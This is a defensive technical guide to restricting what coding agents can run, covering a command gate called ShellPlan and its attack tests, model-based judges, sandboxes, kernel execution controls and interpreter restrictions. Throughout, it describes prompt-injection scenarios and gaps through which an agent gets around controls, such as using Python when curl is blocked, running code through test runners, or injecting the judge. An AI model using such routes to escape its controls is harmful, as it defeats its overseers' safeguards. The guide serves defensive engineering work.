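Li also built a defence called ShellPlan, a command gate that runs the approved command itself instead of passing the text to a shell. It first compiles the line into a plan, a tree of single commands, each with a program name, its arguments and any redirections. For `git status && npm test`, the plan contains two commands and records that the second runs only if the first succeeds. The compiler accepts only a subset of Bash. For example, the program's name must appear literally in the text and can't come from a variable. If a line uses anything outside this subset, ShellPlan refers it for approval.

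ShellPlan then checks each command in the plan. The team's policy must permit the program. For 20 common utilities, including `cat`, `grep` and the read-only uses of Git, a specification also sets out the permitted options, their values and how many file names may follow. An option that isn't in the specification goes to a person, even if it is harmless. The tests suggest that this allowlist for arguments is essential. An earlier prototype without one admitted 32 of 55 test commands that did harm purely through a utility's own features.

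ShellPlan always requires approval to run interpreters such as Python and Bash. Git needs a further check because settings stored in a repository can make it start other programs. ShellPlan reads those settings and starts Git only if all are on an allowlist.

If the whole plan passes, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards and checks the resulting arguments again. It then starts each program directly through execve, the system call a shell would have used. The program file must be outside the project folder, so a repository can't supply its own version of `grep`. Under a read-only policy, a redirection can discard output but can't save it to a file. If the policy permits writing, ShellPlan checks the destination when it approves the line and again when it opens the file, in case something changed in between.

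#### The two guarantees

The first guarantee limits which programs ShellPlan starts. If ShellPlan refers a line for approval, none of the commands in that line run. If it approves the line, it starts only programs in the approved plan that have passed the second check, and a few fixed read-only tests that it uses for its own checks. No part of the text reaches a shell. Li proves the guarantee by induction on the size of the plan. A nested plan is smaller than the plan that contains it, so if the guarantee holds for all smaller plans, it also holds for the larger one.

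The second guarantee covers what the programs do after they start, and it applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. It ensures that no unexpected program starts and that the only files that change are approved output files, the sorting utility's temporary files, and Git's index, a file Git uses to keep track of the project's contents.

The second guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project folder, while the installed programs, environment variables and other machine configuration are trustworthy. The second is that the 20 utilities behave as their specifications describe. Li partly tested this second assumption. Across 1,213 options, the specifications were always right about whether an option takes the next word as its value. Git never started an outside program in 765 runs with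 permitted settings. These tests used particular versions of the utilities, so they are worth repeating after an upgrade.

For a development team, the most important exception is `npm test`. The second guarantee doesn't cover it because npm runs whatever code the project has stored. The guarantee also doesn't cover the test runner `pytest` or the build tool `make`. A team can permit these programs, but ShellPlan then guarantees only how they start. Neither guarantee prevents data from leaking when files are read, and Li explicitly treats reading files outside the project folder as out of scope.

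### Test results for ShellPlan and a model-based judge

Li tested ShellPlan on six collections of attack commands, some from published security advisories and others from systematic variations of shell syntax or the manuals of common utilities. Of the 4,174 commands that had a prohibited effect when Bash ran them, ShellPlan admitted none. A gate that refused every command would get the same result, so Li also tested 161 harmless read-only commands. ShellPlan referred 12 of them, or about 7%, while the two next-strictest vendor checkers referred 28 and 37. ShellPlan also admitted none of 316 commands that were not read-only.

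The next test used working agents. Ten models each attempted 9 attack tasks and 10 harmless tasks under four arrangements, for 760 runs in total. The arrangements were no gate, a conventional gate based on an existing agent's checker, ShellPlan, and a model-based judge, which is a second language model that decides whether a command may run. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate referred for approval failed, although the agent could try another approach.

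| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | None |
| Conventional gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model-based judge | 6 | 87 | About 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The conventional gate stopped very few attacks and caused nine harmless tasks to fail. ShellPlan stopped every attack, but with only 90 runs, it's possible that attacks could still succeed up to about 4% of the time. In a separate set of 250 attack runs, none succeeded against ShellPlan, compared with 146 without a gate. That comparison is a little weaker because Li ran the two setups in different batches on different machines.

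Agents completed 19 fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate. Fifteen of those losses came from four of the ten tasks, which deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, but the four smaller models completed only 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate. Agents often recovered from a refusal by rewriting the command in a simpler form. Of the 54 harmless runs in which ShellPlan referred at least one command, 36 still succeeded.

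The agent completed 13 more harmless tasks under the model-based judge than under ShellPlan, and almost all of this advantage came from the tasks with unsupported syntax. On ordinary development tasks, it completed 50 of 60 under the judge and 49 under ShellPlan. This pattern is expected because a language model can interpret shell features that a strict compiler rejects. The judge's delay of about six seconds per task is roughly 4,700 times ShellPlan's, but it would hardly matter in a job that lasts several minutes. The six successful attacks are a bigger problem, especially if an attacker can keep trying. Because the judge is also a language model, an attacker may be able to influence it through prompt injection, as with the agent.

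Some products already offer such judges. Microsoft has a permission level at which a model assesses each tool call, though Microsoft warns that the assessment can be wrong. OpenAI uses a judge only when the coding agent tries to do something beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this judge as a separate agent that reviews the action in the user's place. OpenAI says that the software blocks the action if it can't parse the judge's answer. A team could combine ShellPlan with a judge by sending the judge only the commands that ShellPlan refers. Li tested them as alternatives, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

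Li tested ShellPlan by replaying 48 recorded agent sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues on GitHub. ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 read-only steps, and the output matched Bash's exactly in every comparison. In 12 sessions from OpenHands, an open-source agent, it admitted none of the 108 read-only steps, because every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Changes of directory and one unlisted program for numbering lines caused about 90% of all referrals. Li regards supporting both as a natural extension. Until someone adds that support, a developer whose agent works like OpenHands would get a prompt at every step and probably switch the gate off.

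Another reason for caution is that this is a preprint by a single author, who designed both the defence and the tests. Li plans to release the code and full proofs only after publication and the end of the disclosure period, so early replication will be difficult. The good results are also for a version that had already been repaired. Two rounds of review found 14 security flaws in earlier versions, and a third found one remaining case in which a policy that permits writing fails to protect some of Git's internal files. The proofs show that the design is sound under its assumptions, but the code can still contain mistakes.

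### Approval must not weaken the sandbox

Any check will sometimes let a harmful command through. A sandbox can limit the damage, but only if approved commands still run inside it. The decision to allow a command should therefore be separate from the decision about what it can access.

ShellPlan follows this rule, since none of its decisions changes the sandbox. VS Code does too. According to Microsoft, an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands even if the user has chosen to approve everything. In Claude Code, the sandbox affects the gate, but an allow rule doesn't switch the sandbox off. With the default settings, sandboxed commands run with fewer prompts, although a specific rule such as the one for `git push` still triggers a prompt. The University of Vermont points out that the sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes but not Claude Code's built-in file-reading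 tool. Only the permission rules can keep that tool away from a password file.

In Codex, by contrast, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses such rules in its own deployment for common harmless commands. They make sense for a command that can't work inside the sandbox, such as viewing a pull request, which needs the network. They are a poor way to reduce prompts, because they remove the sandbox's protection. They are also often unnecessary for that purpose, since in the default preset for projects under version control, Codex already runs commands in the project folder automatically, inside the sandbox. Teams that use Codex should therefore limit allow rules to the few commands that need to leave the sandbox, and check what else those commands can do outside it.

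Adding a separate gate can cause the same problem by accident. Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex as an external tool and disabled Codex's own shell. ShellPlan referred all five attacks that Li tried under the read-only policy, and no files changed. But the external tool ran its commands under an account with few rights and outside Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox would not have contained a command that ShellPlan wrongly approved. A team that connects a gate this way also needs to sandbox the new tool.

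## Blocking programs in the operating system

Suppose the gate allows `npm test` automatically and requires approval for `git push`, as in the earlier example, but one of the project's own test scripts starts Git and pushes a branch. The gate approved the text `npm test` but doesn't check the push, because Node.js starts Git through the operating system without going through the agent's software. Execution control checks the request when the operating system receives it.

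### What happens when a process asks for a program

On Linux, the request reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, as an execve call that names Git's program file. After the kernel opens the file, but before any of Git's code runs, execution control identifies the program, for example by computing a content hash, and looks for a matching rule. If the rules allow Git, the kernel loads it and the push goes ahead. If they don't, the call returns an error to the process that made it. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, a guide to one such control for Linux, shows Bash printing "Operation not permitted" to a user at a terminal. In the example, the test script would get a similar error, and the agent would probably see it in the output of the failed test.

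The same check applies no matter how many programs the agent goes through to run Git, because each program can start another only through the kernel.

Most of these controls use less information than a gate does about what a program will do. They examine the program's file but not its arguments, so they can't allow `git status` and refuse `git push`. They can be used alongside a gate. Ona, a company that provides development environments for people and agents, has a deny list that compares its agent's commands with patterns, and a separate control called Veto that allows or blocks program launches in the kernel, whichever process in the environment starts them.

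A rule that applies to every process also restricts the developer. If an administrator blocks `ssh` on a laptop to contain the agent, the developer can't use it to log in to a server either, since both normally use the same account. A team can avoid this by giving the agent its own account or environment, or by choosing a control that applies only to the agent's process and its descendants.

### Five ways to identify a program

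A rule about Git has to specify which files count as Git. It can identify them by name, path, content hash, publisher's signature or provenance, meaning who installed or built them. Files on a developer's machine change often, and each kind of rule handles those changes differently.

| Identity | After a rename | For a copy in another folder | After an update | After a local rebuild | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
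| Name | Stops matching | Matches | Matches | Matches | Very little, but a match proves very little |
| Path | Stops matching | Doesn't match | Matches if the new file replaces the old one | Matches if the build writes to the same place | Controlling who can write to the folder |
| Content hash | Matches | Matches | Stops matching | Stops matching, unless every byte is the same | A new hash for every version |
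| Publisher's signature | Matches | Matches | Usually matches | Stops matching, unless the builder has the publisher's key | Following changes of certificate, and separate rules for unsigned programs |
| Provenance | Depends on where the system keeps its record | fapolicyd refuses it | Matches if a trusted installer made the update | Stops matching, unless the system trusts the build tool | Installing everything through trusted channels |

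When a rule stops matching a program, an allowlist blocks the program, while a denylist lets it run again, possibly without anyone noticing. Matching by content hash therefore makes an allowlist strict, because it blocks tampered files, but a denylist by hash covers only the exact versions entered in it.

App Control for Business, the execution control built into Windows, has a file name rule that by default reads the original name recorded inside the file, which doesn't change when the file is renamed on disk. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, which uses the product's older name, such a rule usually still works after the program is updated but is less secure than a hash rule.

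The security of a **path** rule depends on who can write to the folder. Microsoft therefore ranks path rules below signature rules, and by default App Control accepts an allowed path only if administrators alone can write there. This is awkward for developers, who often keep compilers and several versions of Node.js in their home folders, where they (and their agents) can write.

**Content hashes** are precise but take a lot of work to maintain. If a developer uses 30 tools that each release a new version monthly, the list needs 360 new hashes a year. App Control reduces this work slightly by leaving the signature out of the hash, so a rule still works if the publisher re-signs an unchanged program.

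**Signatures** avoid most of this work. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the operating system uses the matching certificate to check who signed it. Microsoft gives the example of a department whose servers run software from a few known suppliers and one unsigned program of its own. The administrator allows the suppliers' software by publisher and the internal program by hash. Supplier updates then need no policy change, but each update of the internal program needs a new hash. A signature rule can also require a minimum version, to block old releases with known flaws.

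Signature rules are convenient because one rule can cover many programs, but that breadth is also their weakness. Santa, an open-source tool that controls which programs can run on macOS, can match one program from one developer, everything signed with one certificate, or everything from one developer organisation. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, part of Santa's documentation, recommends care with the broadest of these. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked, so if a publisher loses control of its key, an administrator has to change the rule.

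**Provenance** rules list trusted installers instead of individual programs. On Red Hat's Linux, fapolicyd trusts a program if the system's package manager installed it, and the package manager automatically reports later updates to fapolicyd. On Windows, an administrator can designate a managed installer, such as Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* explains that Windows monitors the installer and its child processes and tags the files they write, so App Control can allow those files without a rule for each.

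The tags work less well for software that updates itself, because the files it downloads have no tag and might not run. The same can happen when an installer generates a program and immediately starts it. npm installs many of a project's tools, but it can't be a managed installer because it is a script and only `.exe` files qualify. A team would have to designate Node.js instead, and Windows would then tag the files that any JavaScript program wrote, including a program that an injected instruction had told the agent to create. Microsoft also warns that users or malware may be able to defeat the policy's purpose if a managed installer runs with a standard user's privileges, which is how developers normally run npm.

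### Veto, from a rule to a decision

Veto combines several of these identities. An administrator names a program by its full path, such as `/usr/bin/curl`, or by its bare name, such as `npx`. Veto finds the matching files in the environment and hashes the contents of each with SHA-256, a standard hashing method. It then uses the hashes to decide whether a program may run. The policy keeps the path or name the administrator gave, so that Veto can find the program again after a change.

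Each Veto rule either audits a program, which lets it run and records the launch, or blocks it from running. Veto is a denylist because it has no allow rules and lets a program run unless a block rule matches it.

Suppose the team that worries about its `.env` file adds an audit rule for the network client `curl`. New environments start with the rule, but running environments keep their old policy until someone restarts them. After a week, the team checks the audit log, which can show the file name and full hash for each match. (Ona offers these log entries as a preview feature, so not every customer has them.) The team might find that the project's own setup script uses `curl` to fetch a tool. It then changes the script, switches the rule from audit to block, restarts a test environment and confirms that `curl` fails to launch.

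When a process later tries to start `curl`, the kernel hashes the file and compares the result with the blocked hashes. According to an earlier version of Ona's documentation, the hash check and the decision use the same open file within the same execve call, so nobody can swap the file between the two. Renaming the program, copying it unchanged or reaching it through a link doesn't change the decision. A block rule also prevents processes from reading, copying or modifying the blocked file, which makes it harder to create an altered version from it.

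Ona documents several limits:

- If the program's bytes change, it has a new identity. Veto watches for changes and refreshes its hashes, but only on a best-effort basis. A change that it doesn't observe may go uncovered until the next complete refresh.
- If Veto can't find or hash the program that a rule names, the rule has no effect on it.
- If an internal failure prevents the kernel from computing a hash at launch, the program runs. Veto fails open in this case.
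- Veto can't block the programs that Ona itself needs to operate the environment.
- If two paths lead to identical files, they share a decision, and a block rule for one overrides an audit rule for the other.

The last of these can surprise people on small Linux systems where a single binary provides dozens of commands under different names, because blocking one name would block them all. Blocking a shell is riskier still because it also stops every script that depends on that shell. Ona warns that this can make an environment unusable.

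Failing open is reasonable for a company whose customers need working environments, but it means a block rule shouldn't be the only thing keeping an agent from a publishing token. According to North Pole Security, Santa instead has a FailClosed setting that lets the administrator choose what happens when Santa can't read a program file.

Ona argues for blocking programs in the kernel because an agent can discover and circumvent controls that run above the kernel, but can't unload Veto or change its configuration. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though the reasoning about renamed files is sound. The argument doesn't address whether the denylist is complete, and an incomplete denylist has the same gaps when the kernel enforces it.

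### What Windows, macOS and Linux provide

A team that doesn't use Ona can build something similar from controls made for each operating system. These controls differ a good deal, partly because they were designed for different machines.

| Mechanism | Whose programs it checks | What it can decide by | A program without a rule | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Control (Windows) | Every process on the machine | Hash, name, path, signature, provenance, reputation | Blocked | Which arguments to permit |
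| Santa (macOS) | Every process on the machine | Hash, signature, path, and expressions about the launch | Allowed, blocked or held for approval | Whether a permitted program's code is safe |
| fapolicyd (Linux) | Regular users' processes | Provenance, path, hash, file type, user | Blocked | What the root account runs |
| Landlock (Linux) | One process and its descendants | Folder or file | Blocked, if the rules cover execution | Whose program a permitted file is |
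| No-execute mount (Linux) | Every process | Filesystem | Unaffected elsewhere | Any exception within the filesystem |

#### App Control for Business

App Control can serve as a full allowlist. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* describes the order in which it checks files. App Control first blocks any file that matches a deny rule, then allows any that matches an allow rule. Next, if the policy permits, it allows files with a managed-installer tag or a record of good reputation. It can then look up an unknown file's reputation in the Intelligent Security Graph, a Microsoft cloud service that uses AI models. It blocks all remaining files.

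The reputation check is a poor basis for allowing important tools, because a build would then depend on how an outside service rates each new file. Microsoft advises using explicit rules or managed installers wherever possible.

App Control policies cover only kernel-mode code, such as drivers, until an administrator turns on an option that extends them to ordinary programs. With that option on, App Control checks everything that runs, including parts of Windows. A policy that doesn't trust Windows' own signers can slow the machine or prevent it from starting properly, so one of Microsoft's templates is a sensible starting point.

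Audit mode can still affect how a machine runs. Some programs that run scripts may block code or give it fewer privileges even when the policy is only recording. App Control also doesn't reuse its earlier decisions for policies in audit mode, so a trial may slow the machine more than the final policy would.

App Control can also tag the processes it approves, and Windows Firewall can use the tag to control which of them may connect to the network. This helps when a project needs a program that has no reason to send data anywhere.

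#### Santa

Santa applies the most specific rule that matches a program. It checks the hash of one signed build first, then the hash of the whole file, the individual program, the certificate and finally the developer organisation. A team can therefore allow everything from a publisher except its cloud-storage program, or block everything from the publisher except that program. With the second set of rules, Claude Code and App Control would still block the cloud-storage program, because they check deny rules first.

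If no rule matches, Santa checks path patterns and the validity of the signature, and then applies the default for its mode. Monitor mode allows unknown programs and Lockdown mode blocks them. Standalone mode holds each unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or a password, and then creates a local rule for it. This resembles the "ask" decision of a command gate, except that an agent cannot supply a fingerprint, though the user can still approve too many programs.

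Santa can also check more details of a launch than most execution controls can. An administrator can write an expression that considers the program's arguments, environment variables, working directory and user. In principle, Santa could then refuse `git push` while allowing `git status`, even when a test script starts Git. Santa would check the arguments Git actually receives, which avoids the part of the gates' parsing problem that the shell causes, though a list of bad arguments can still be incomplete. However, Santa can't reuse decisions from such expressions, so it has to evaluate the rule at every launch.

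From version 2026.9, a rule in Workshop, North Pole Security's management product for Santa, can label a run of Claude Code and everything it starts, and other rules can test for the label. An administrator could then block a deployment tool for the agent while the developer keeps using it in another window. This largely removes the drawback of a machine-wide rule.

According to Santa's project page, nobody can block Santa itself or the certificate that signs macOS's own components. This prevents an administrator from disabling the computer, but it also means a team has to name each Apple command-line tool it wants to block.

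#### fapolicyd

On Linux, fapolicyd by default blocks programs that aren't in the package manager's records. An administrator can trust additional files individually, or write rules that depend on the user or the program making the request. If the agent has its own account, these rules can give it different permissions from the developer's.

Red Hat's *Restricting the execution of applications by using the fapolicyd RHEL system role* says that fapolicyd stops unauthorised programs only when regular users run them. Processes that run as root, the administrator account, are exempt. This matters for CI because many jobs run as root inside a container.

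The other gap is that, by default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a trusted file still has its original contents. Red Hat describes how to turn on a comparison of SHA-256 hashes, which is safer than comparing file sizes but slower. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon*, which documents the same software for Oracle Linux, recommends leaving these checks off because they raise the risk of system deadlock, where processes wait for each other forever. I would be inclined to follow Oracle on a machine where only root can change the trusted files, and to test the hash check elsewhere.

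#### Landlock and no-execute mounts

Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel that lets a process restrict itself without an administrator's help. The process first lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing or executing files, and then grants exceptions for particular files or folders (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). In Salaün's example, a process may read and execute files only under `/usr`, where Linux keeps most installed programs. Once the process has applied the rules, it and its descendants can add more but cannot remove any.

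Landlock suits agents well because the agent's software, or a small program that starts it, can apply the rules before the model's first command. The rules then cover every shell, package manager and test runner in the session without affecting the developer's other windows. Before an ordinary process can use Landlock, it must also give up the ability to gain privileges by starting programs such as `sudo`, so the agent's commands can't gain privileges that way either.

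Landlock's rules grant access by location, though, so a rule that allows execution in `/usr` covers every program there. Rules can only grant access, so a team that wants to allow everything in `/usr` except one network client has to list the permitted parts separately. Landlock also depends on the kernel version. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock at all, Salaün's sample code continues without restrictions, which is sensible for a text editor but probably wrong for an agent that reads strangers' pull requests.

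A no-execute mount is simpler. An administrator attaches a filesystem, such as the one for temporary files, with an option that makes the kernel refuse to start any program stored there. The option applies to all users and allows no exceptions. It doesn't stop an interpreter stored elsewhere from reading and running a script on that filesystem. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes a way for interpreters to check with the kernel whether a script is allowed to execute before running it, but interpreters that don't make this check can still run the script.

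### Writable or executable, but not both

Path rules, Landlock and no-execute mounts become unreliable if the agent can write to a folder it can also start programs from. An injected instruction could make the agent download a program into that folder and run it. The usual remedy is to make each location either writable or executable for the agent, but never both. The agent can then still save a hostile program but can't start it, and it can't alter the programs it is able to start. App Control applies the same idea when it checks who can write to an allowed path.

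navikt's *cplt*, a sandbox for coding agents on macOS and Linux, shows how the rule works in practice. It lets the agent read and write in the system's temporary folders but blocks execution there, and it does the same by default for the macOS folder where applications keep cached files. These limits apply to every process the agent starts. In the other direction, cplt lets GitHub Copilot load its own compiled modules but prevents the agent from replacing them.

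Even these modest limits need exceptions. Some development tools, such as Playwright, which controls web browsers for tests, store compiled programs in the cache folder and run them from there. navikt lets the developer exempt a single tool's folder, and labels the setting that exempts the entire cache as dangerous. For temporary files, cplt gives each session its own scratch folder, and navikt recommends using it instead of letting programs run from the shared temporary folders.

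Compilation is a more basic problem, because it creates new programs that are meant to be run. When an agent tests a project in Rust, a compiled language, the build tool writes a test program into the project's output folder and immediately starts it. A strict rule allows the program to be written but blocks it from running. The same happens with Go, although its test command normally puts the program in a temporary folder. The rule affects projects written only in Python or JavaScript much less, because their tests run inside an interpreter that is already installed, but some of their packages may compile parts of themselves during installation.

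The team can exempt the output folder and keep the rule everywhere else, or it can trust whatever an approved compiler produces, as Santa can do for locally built programs. Either way, the agent can create new programs and run them. Splitting the work between one process that can only write to the folder and another that can only execute from it doesn't help much, because the agent writes the source code and so determines what the compiled program does. For compiled languages, the rule can block ready-made programs from elsewhere, but the sandbox has to limit what newly built ones can access.

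## Handling interpreters, compilers and build tools

Suppose the team that worries about its `.env` file wants to stop its agent from downloading anything, so it configures the operating system to block `curl` by content hash. The kernel will not run `curl`, even from a renamed copy. But Python stays available because the team's server is written in it, and the agent can still download files with Python's standard library.

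### What a block removes and what it leaves

A program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. The kernel allows or denies each request based mainly on the process's account, sandbox and other limits, and normally not on what the program is for. A general-purpose interpreter such as Python or Node.js can make almost any of these requests for whatever code it runs.

The kernel permits an ordinary process in the agent's session to perform certain operations, such as reading certain files and connecting to certain addresses. A dedicated program like `curl` uses few of these operations, while an unrestricted interpreter can use practically all of them. If a team blocks a program that uses only these operations but leaves an interpreter available, the agent can still perform practically all of them through the interpreter, though less conveniently.

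Losing a convenient tool hinders an agent less than it hinders a person, because a language model can write a short replacement in seconds. NVIDIA notes that agents increasingly write and run throwaway scripts as part of their normal work.

The argument applies only to actions in *P*. If the account can't read a file, Python can't read it either, and if the sandbox refuses all network connections, Python code can't make one (unless it exploits a flaw in the sandbox or the kernel). Blocking a program such as `sudo` does remove a capability, because it runs with more privileges than the process that started it and can do things outside *P*.

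The argument also applies only to interpreters with free access to the system. The Linux kernel documentation contrasts Python on a server, which can make any system call, with a web browser's JavaScript engine, which should already be sandboxed. A defender can therefore make *P* smaller, limit the code an interpreter accepts, or put a check between the interpreter and the kernel.

### One blocked download under four restrictions

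Suppose the agent reads a bug report that contains an injected instruction to download a program from an attacker's address and send back the database password. If the agent follows the instruction, the outcome depends on which restriction the team has chosen.

| Restriction | `curl` | Python | The password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name rule against `curl` | Doesn't start under that name | Can download the program | Can leave the machine |
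| Hash rule against `curl` | Doesn't start under any name, unless its bytes change | Can download the program | Can leave the machine |
| Network restriction on every process in the session | Starts, but can't reach the attacker's address | Can't reach the attacker's address | Readable, but can't go straight to the attacker |
| Credential restriction that keeps the password out of the session | Can download the program | Can download the program | Isn't there to steal |

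Replacing the name rule with a hash rule improves only the `curl` column. It helps if the attacker relies on a renamed copy of `curl`, but not if the agent uses Python. The network restriction covers both programs because it applies to the connection. The credential restriction doesn't prevent the download, and the agent could still send out source code, but the password stays safe even if the network rules have a gap. The team should use both the network and credential restrictions.

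OpenAI ran into this problem when it built a sandbox for Codex on Windows. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the first prototype had to work without administrator rights, so it could not use Windows Firewall. Instead, it made common tools' connections fail by changing their network settings, and it put dummy scripts in front of the real SSH programs. This stopped much of the ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory" because a program that made its own connections could ignore it. Many harmless programs make their own connections, so the prototype would have failed even without an attacker.

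OpenAI then considered firewall rules for particular program files. A rule could block Python everywhere on the machine, including for the developer, but couldn't block only a Python process started by the agent. The final design runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts. The firewall blocks all outbound connections from one account, and Codex uses another for commands that may use the network. Any Python process that the agent starts runs under one of these accounts, so any restriction on that account applies to it. Setup now needs administrator rights, which the prototype was meant to avoid.

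### Permission to run tests is permission to run code

Even an allowlist without Python, Node.js or Bash may include programs that run whatever code the project supplies. In *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*, Gregory, an engineer at the data-security company Formal, considers what Claude Code could do on a laptop if it may edit project files and run a few common development commands without asking. In TypeScript and Go, the languages Formal works in, this combination often lets the agent run any program.

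The simplest case is a test runner. It executes test files, which the agent edits as part of its work. If the team lets the agent edit and run tests without approval, the agent can run any code that fits in a test, whatever other programs the list forbids. Other development tools work in much the same way but take their code from different places.

| Tool | Where the code can come from | Does the agent normally need to edit it? |
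|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Test files | Yes |
| Linter | A configuration file, which may itself be a program | Rarely |
| Code generator | Instructions inside source files | Sometimes |
| Package scripts and `make` | Commands stored in the project | Sometimes, for example to add a dependency |
| Container builder | The files that describe the container | Rarely |
| File watcher, which rebuilds or tests the project after each change | Any source file | Yes |

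The last column suggests that a team can partly address the problem by requiring approval for changes to linter settings, stored commands and container files, which most tasks don't change. Requiring approval for changes to test files and source code would make the agent nearly useless.

Compilers need similar care. The agent can run the programs they produce, and some build commands can also start other programs when given certain arguments, as Gregory found with Go. A rule that allows "the build" may therefore permit much more than compilation, even if nobody runs the finished program.

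Controlling the agent's commands isn't enough when a file watcher is running. The developer often starts the watcher in another window before the agent begins work. When the agent saves a file, the watcher runs the changed code with the developer's full permissions, without the agent proposing a command for anyone to approve. Gregory recommends running watchers in containers if the agent can affect the code they run.

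Permission to use Docker, a common tool for building and running containers, can give the agent more access than the developer's own account has, because Docker's background service normally runs as root. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who want the agent to use it have to let it run outside. Docker is a good candidate for a rule that requires the user's approval every time.

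### Removing the interpreter

The most direct approach is to uninstall the interpreter or block it with execution control. If no process in the session can start Python, no Python script can run there, however well the agent writes it. The team also doesn't have to maintain a policy for what scripts may do.

Removing interpreters is difficult because a normal machine has several. Many Linux systems include Bash, Perl and Python because their own tools depend on them, and some text editors and databases can also run scripts. Removing one interpreter achieves little if another remains with the same permissions. The project or the agent may also need an interpreter. A team can't test a Python server without Python, and the agents described so far use a shell for almost everything, although ShellPlan shows that a gate can start simple programs without one.

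Removing interpreters altogether makes most sense when the task is narrow, such as converting a set of files, and its tools are compiled binaries. Removing only the interpreters that the project doesn't use also helps, because it leaves fewer to confine. The main difficulty is in setting up the machine, since a missing interpreter may break an installer or maintenance tool that nobody knew depended on it.

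### Running only approved scripts

Another option is to keep the interpreter but let it run only trusted scripts. On Linux, this requires changing the interpreter, because the kernel checks Python when it starts but treats the script it reads as ordinary data. For the same reason, a no-execute mount doesn't stop Python from running scripts stored on it.

An interpreter can use the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag to check whether the kernel would allow a script to execute. The kernel checks the file's permissions, any no-execute mount and any further security rules, then returns the result without running the script. If the check fails, the interpreter is supposed to stop. Two settings on the process, called securebits, specify how strictly the interpreter should behave. One covers script files, and the other covers code that a user types or passes to the interpreter as text.

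| Script files must pass the check | Typed code forbidden | What the interpreter does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Runs everything, but can still make the check so that administrators can record the result | Preparing for a stricter policy |
| Yes | No | Runs approved files and any typed code | A person's ordinary session |
| No | Yes | Runs script files and refuses typed code | A service whose scripts something else already verifies |
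| Yes | Yes | Runs approved files only | A service with a fixed set of scripts |

Only the last row gives much protection against an agent that might follow an injected instruction, because an agent can supply typed code as easily as it can write a file. The Linux kernel documentation recommends locking the settings everywhere except in test environments, so that a later process can't turn them off.

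#### Which interpreters cooperate

The kernel cannot force an interpreter to check whether a script may run. According to *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*, Linux 6.14 added support for this check and included a sample interpreter that shows other developers what to change. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference listed Python, Perl and Bash as interpreters that still needed those changes, along with the standard C library, which loads shared code for other programs. CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux, used an earlier form of the idea for more than a decade, but with its own modified interpreters.

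In Python, such a check could go in an audit hook. According to *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, a 2024 proposal for the kernel feature, Python 3.8 introduced these hooks, which let an organisation add its own checks when Python is about to interpret code. Somebody still has to write and install those checks. A team shouldn't assume that its Python or Bash makes the kernel check until it has seen the interpreter refuse to run a harmless unapproved script.

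Even if an interpreter checks a script before running it, another process might change the file between the check and the read. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a proposal from August 2025, would let the interpreter block changes during that time. A simpler precaution is to keep approved scripts in a folder the agent can't write to.

App Control on Windows has a comparable feature called script enforcement. PowerShell runs approved scripts normally and runs other scripts in a mode that limits their access to the system. The older Windows Script Host blocks unapproved scripts. The Windows command processor doesn't check batch files, although App Control still checks the programs they start. Script enforcement also works only with interpreters that support it, so a team should test its versions of Python and Node.js and assume they don't support it unless the tests show that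 they do.

Script controls greatly hinder a coding agent on either system, because the agent has to run code it has just written, and an approval made in advance can't cover code that doesn't exist yet. If the team exempts the project folder, it approves whatever the agent writes there. Script controls therefore suit an agent that runs a fixed set of maintenance scripts better than one that develops software.

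### Permissions inside Node.js and Deno

Some language runtimes, the programs that execute code, can restrict what that code does. Node.js has a permission option that blocks access to files, child processes and certain other features unless the user grants it. Recent versions can also restrict network access. A team could let its tests read the project and write only to an output folder, which would prevent a faulty test from deleting files elsewhere.

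Node.js's developers describe its permission model as a seat belt for trusted code and say it doesn't protect against malicious code. It is useful against mistakes, but an injected instruction can lead an agent to write code meant to bypass the restrictions.

Deno, another runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, has much stricter defaults. A program normally can't access the network or environment variables, start other programs, or freely read or write files. The user can grant access to a single folder or host. The main limit is that if Deno lets the code start another program, Deno's restrictions don't apply to that program, which has whatever access the account and sandbox give it. This exception can be large because test suites often start browsers, databases or compilers.

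In both runtimes, a package normally shares the permissions of the application that loads it. If the server is allowed to contact a payment provider, so is every package it loads into the same process. Permissions usually come from command-line options, so the team has to set them somewhere the agent can't edit. These runtimes are easy to try in a JavaScript project, but the team's Python server would still need another way to restrict what it can do.

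### Interpreters that check a policy

A team can also replace the interpreter with one that checks each operation before passing it to the system. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has released two such tools. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, which runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. The scripts can open files or contact the network only through Rex's functions, which check each request against a policy first. If the policy forbids a request, the script gets an error and the request never reaches the kernel.

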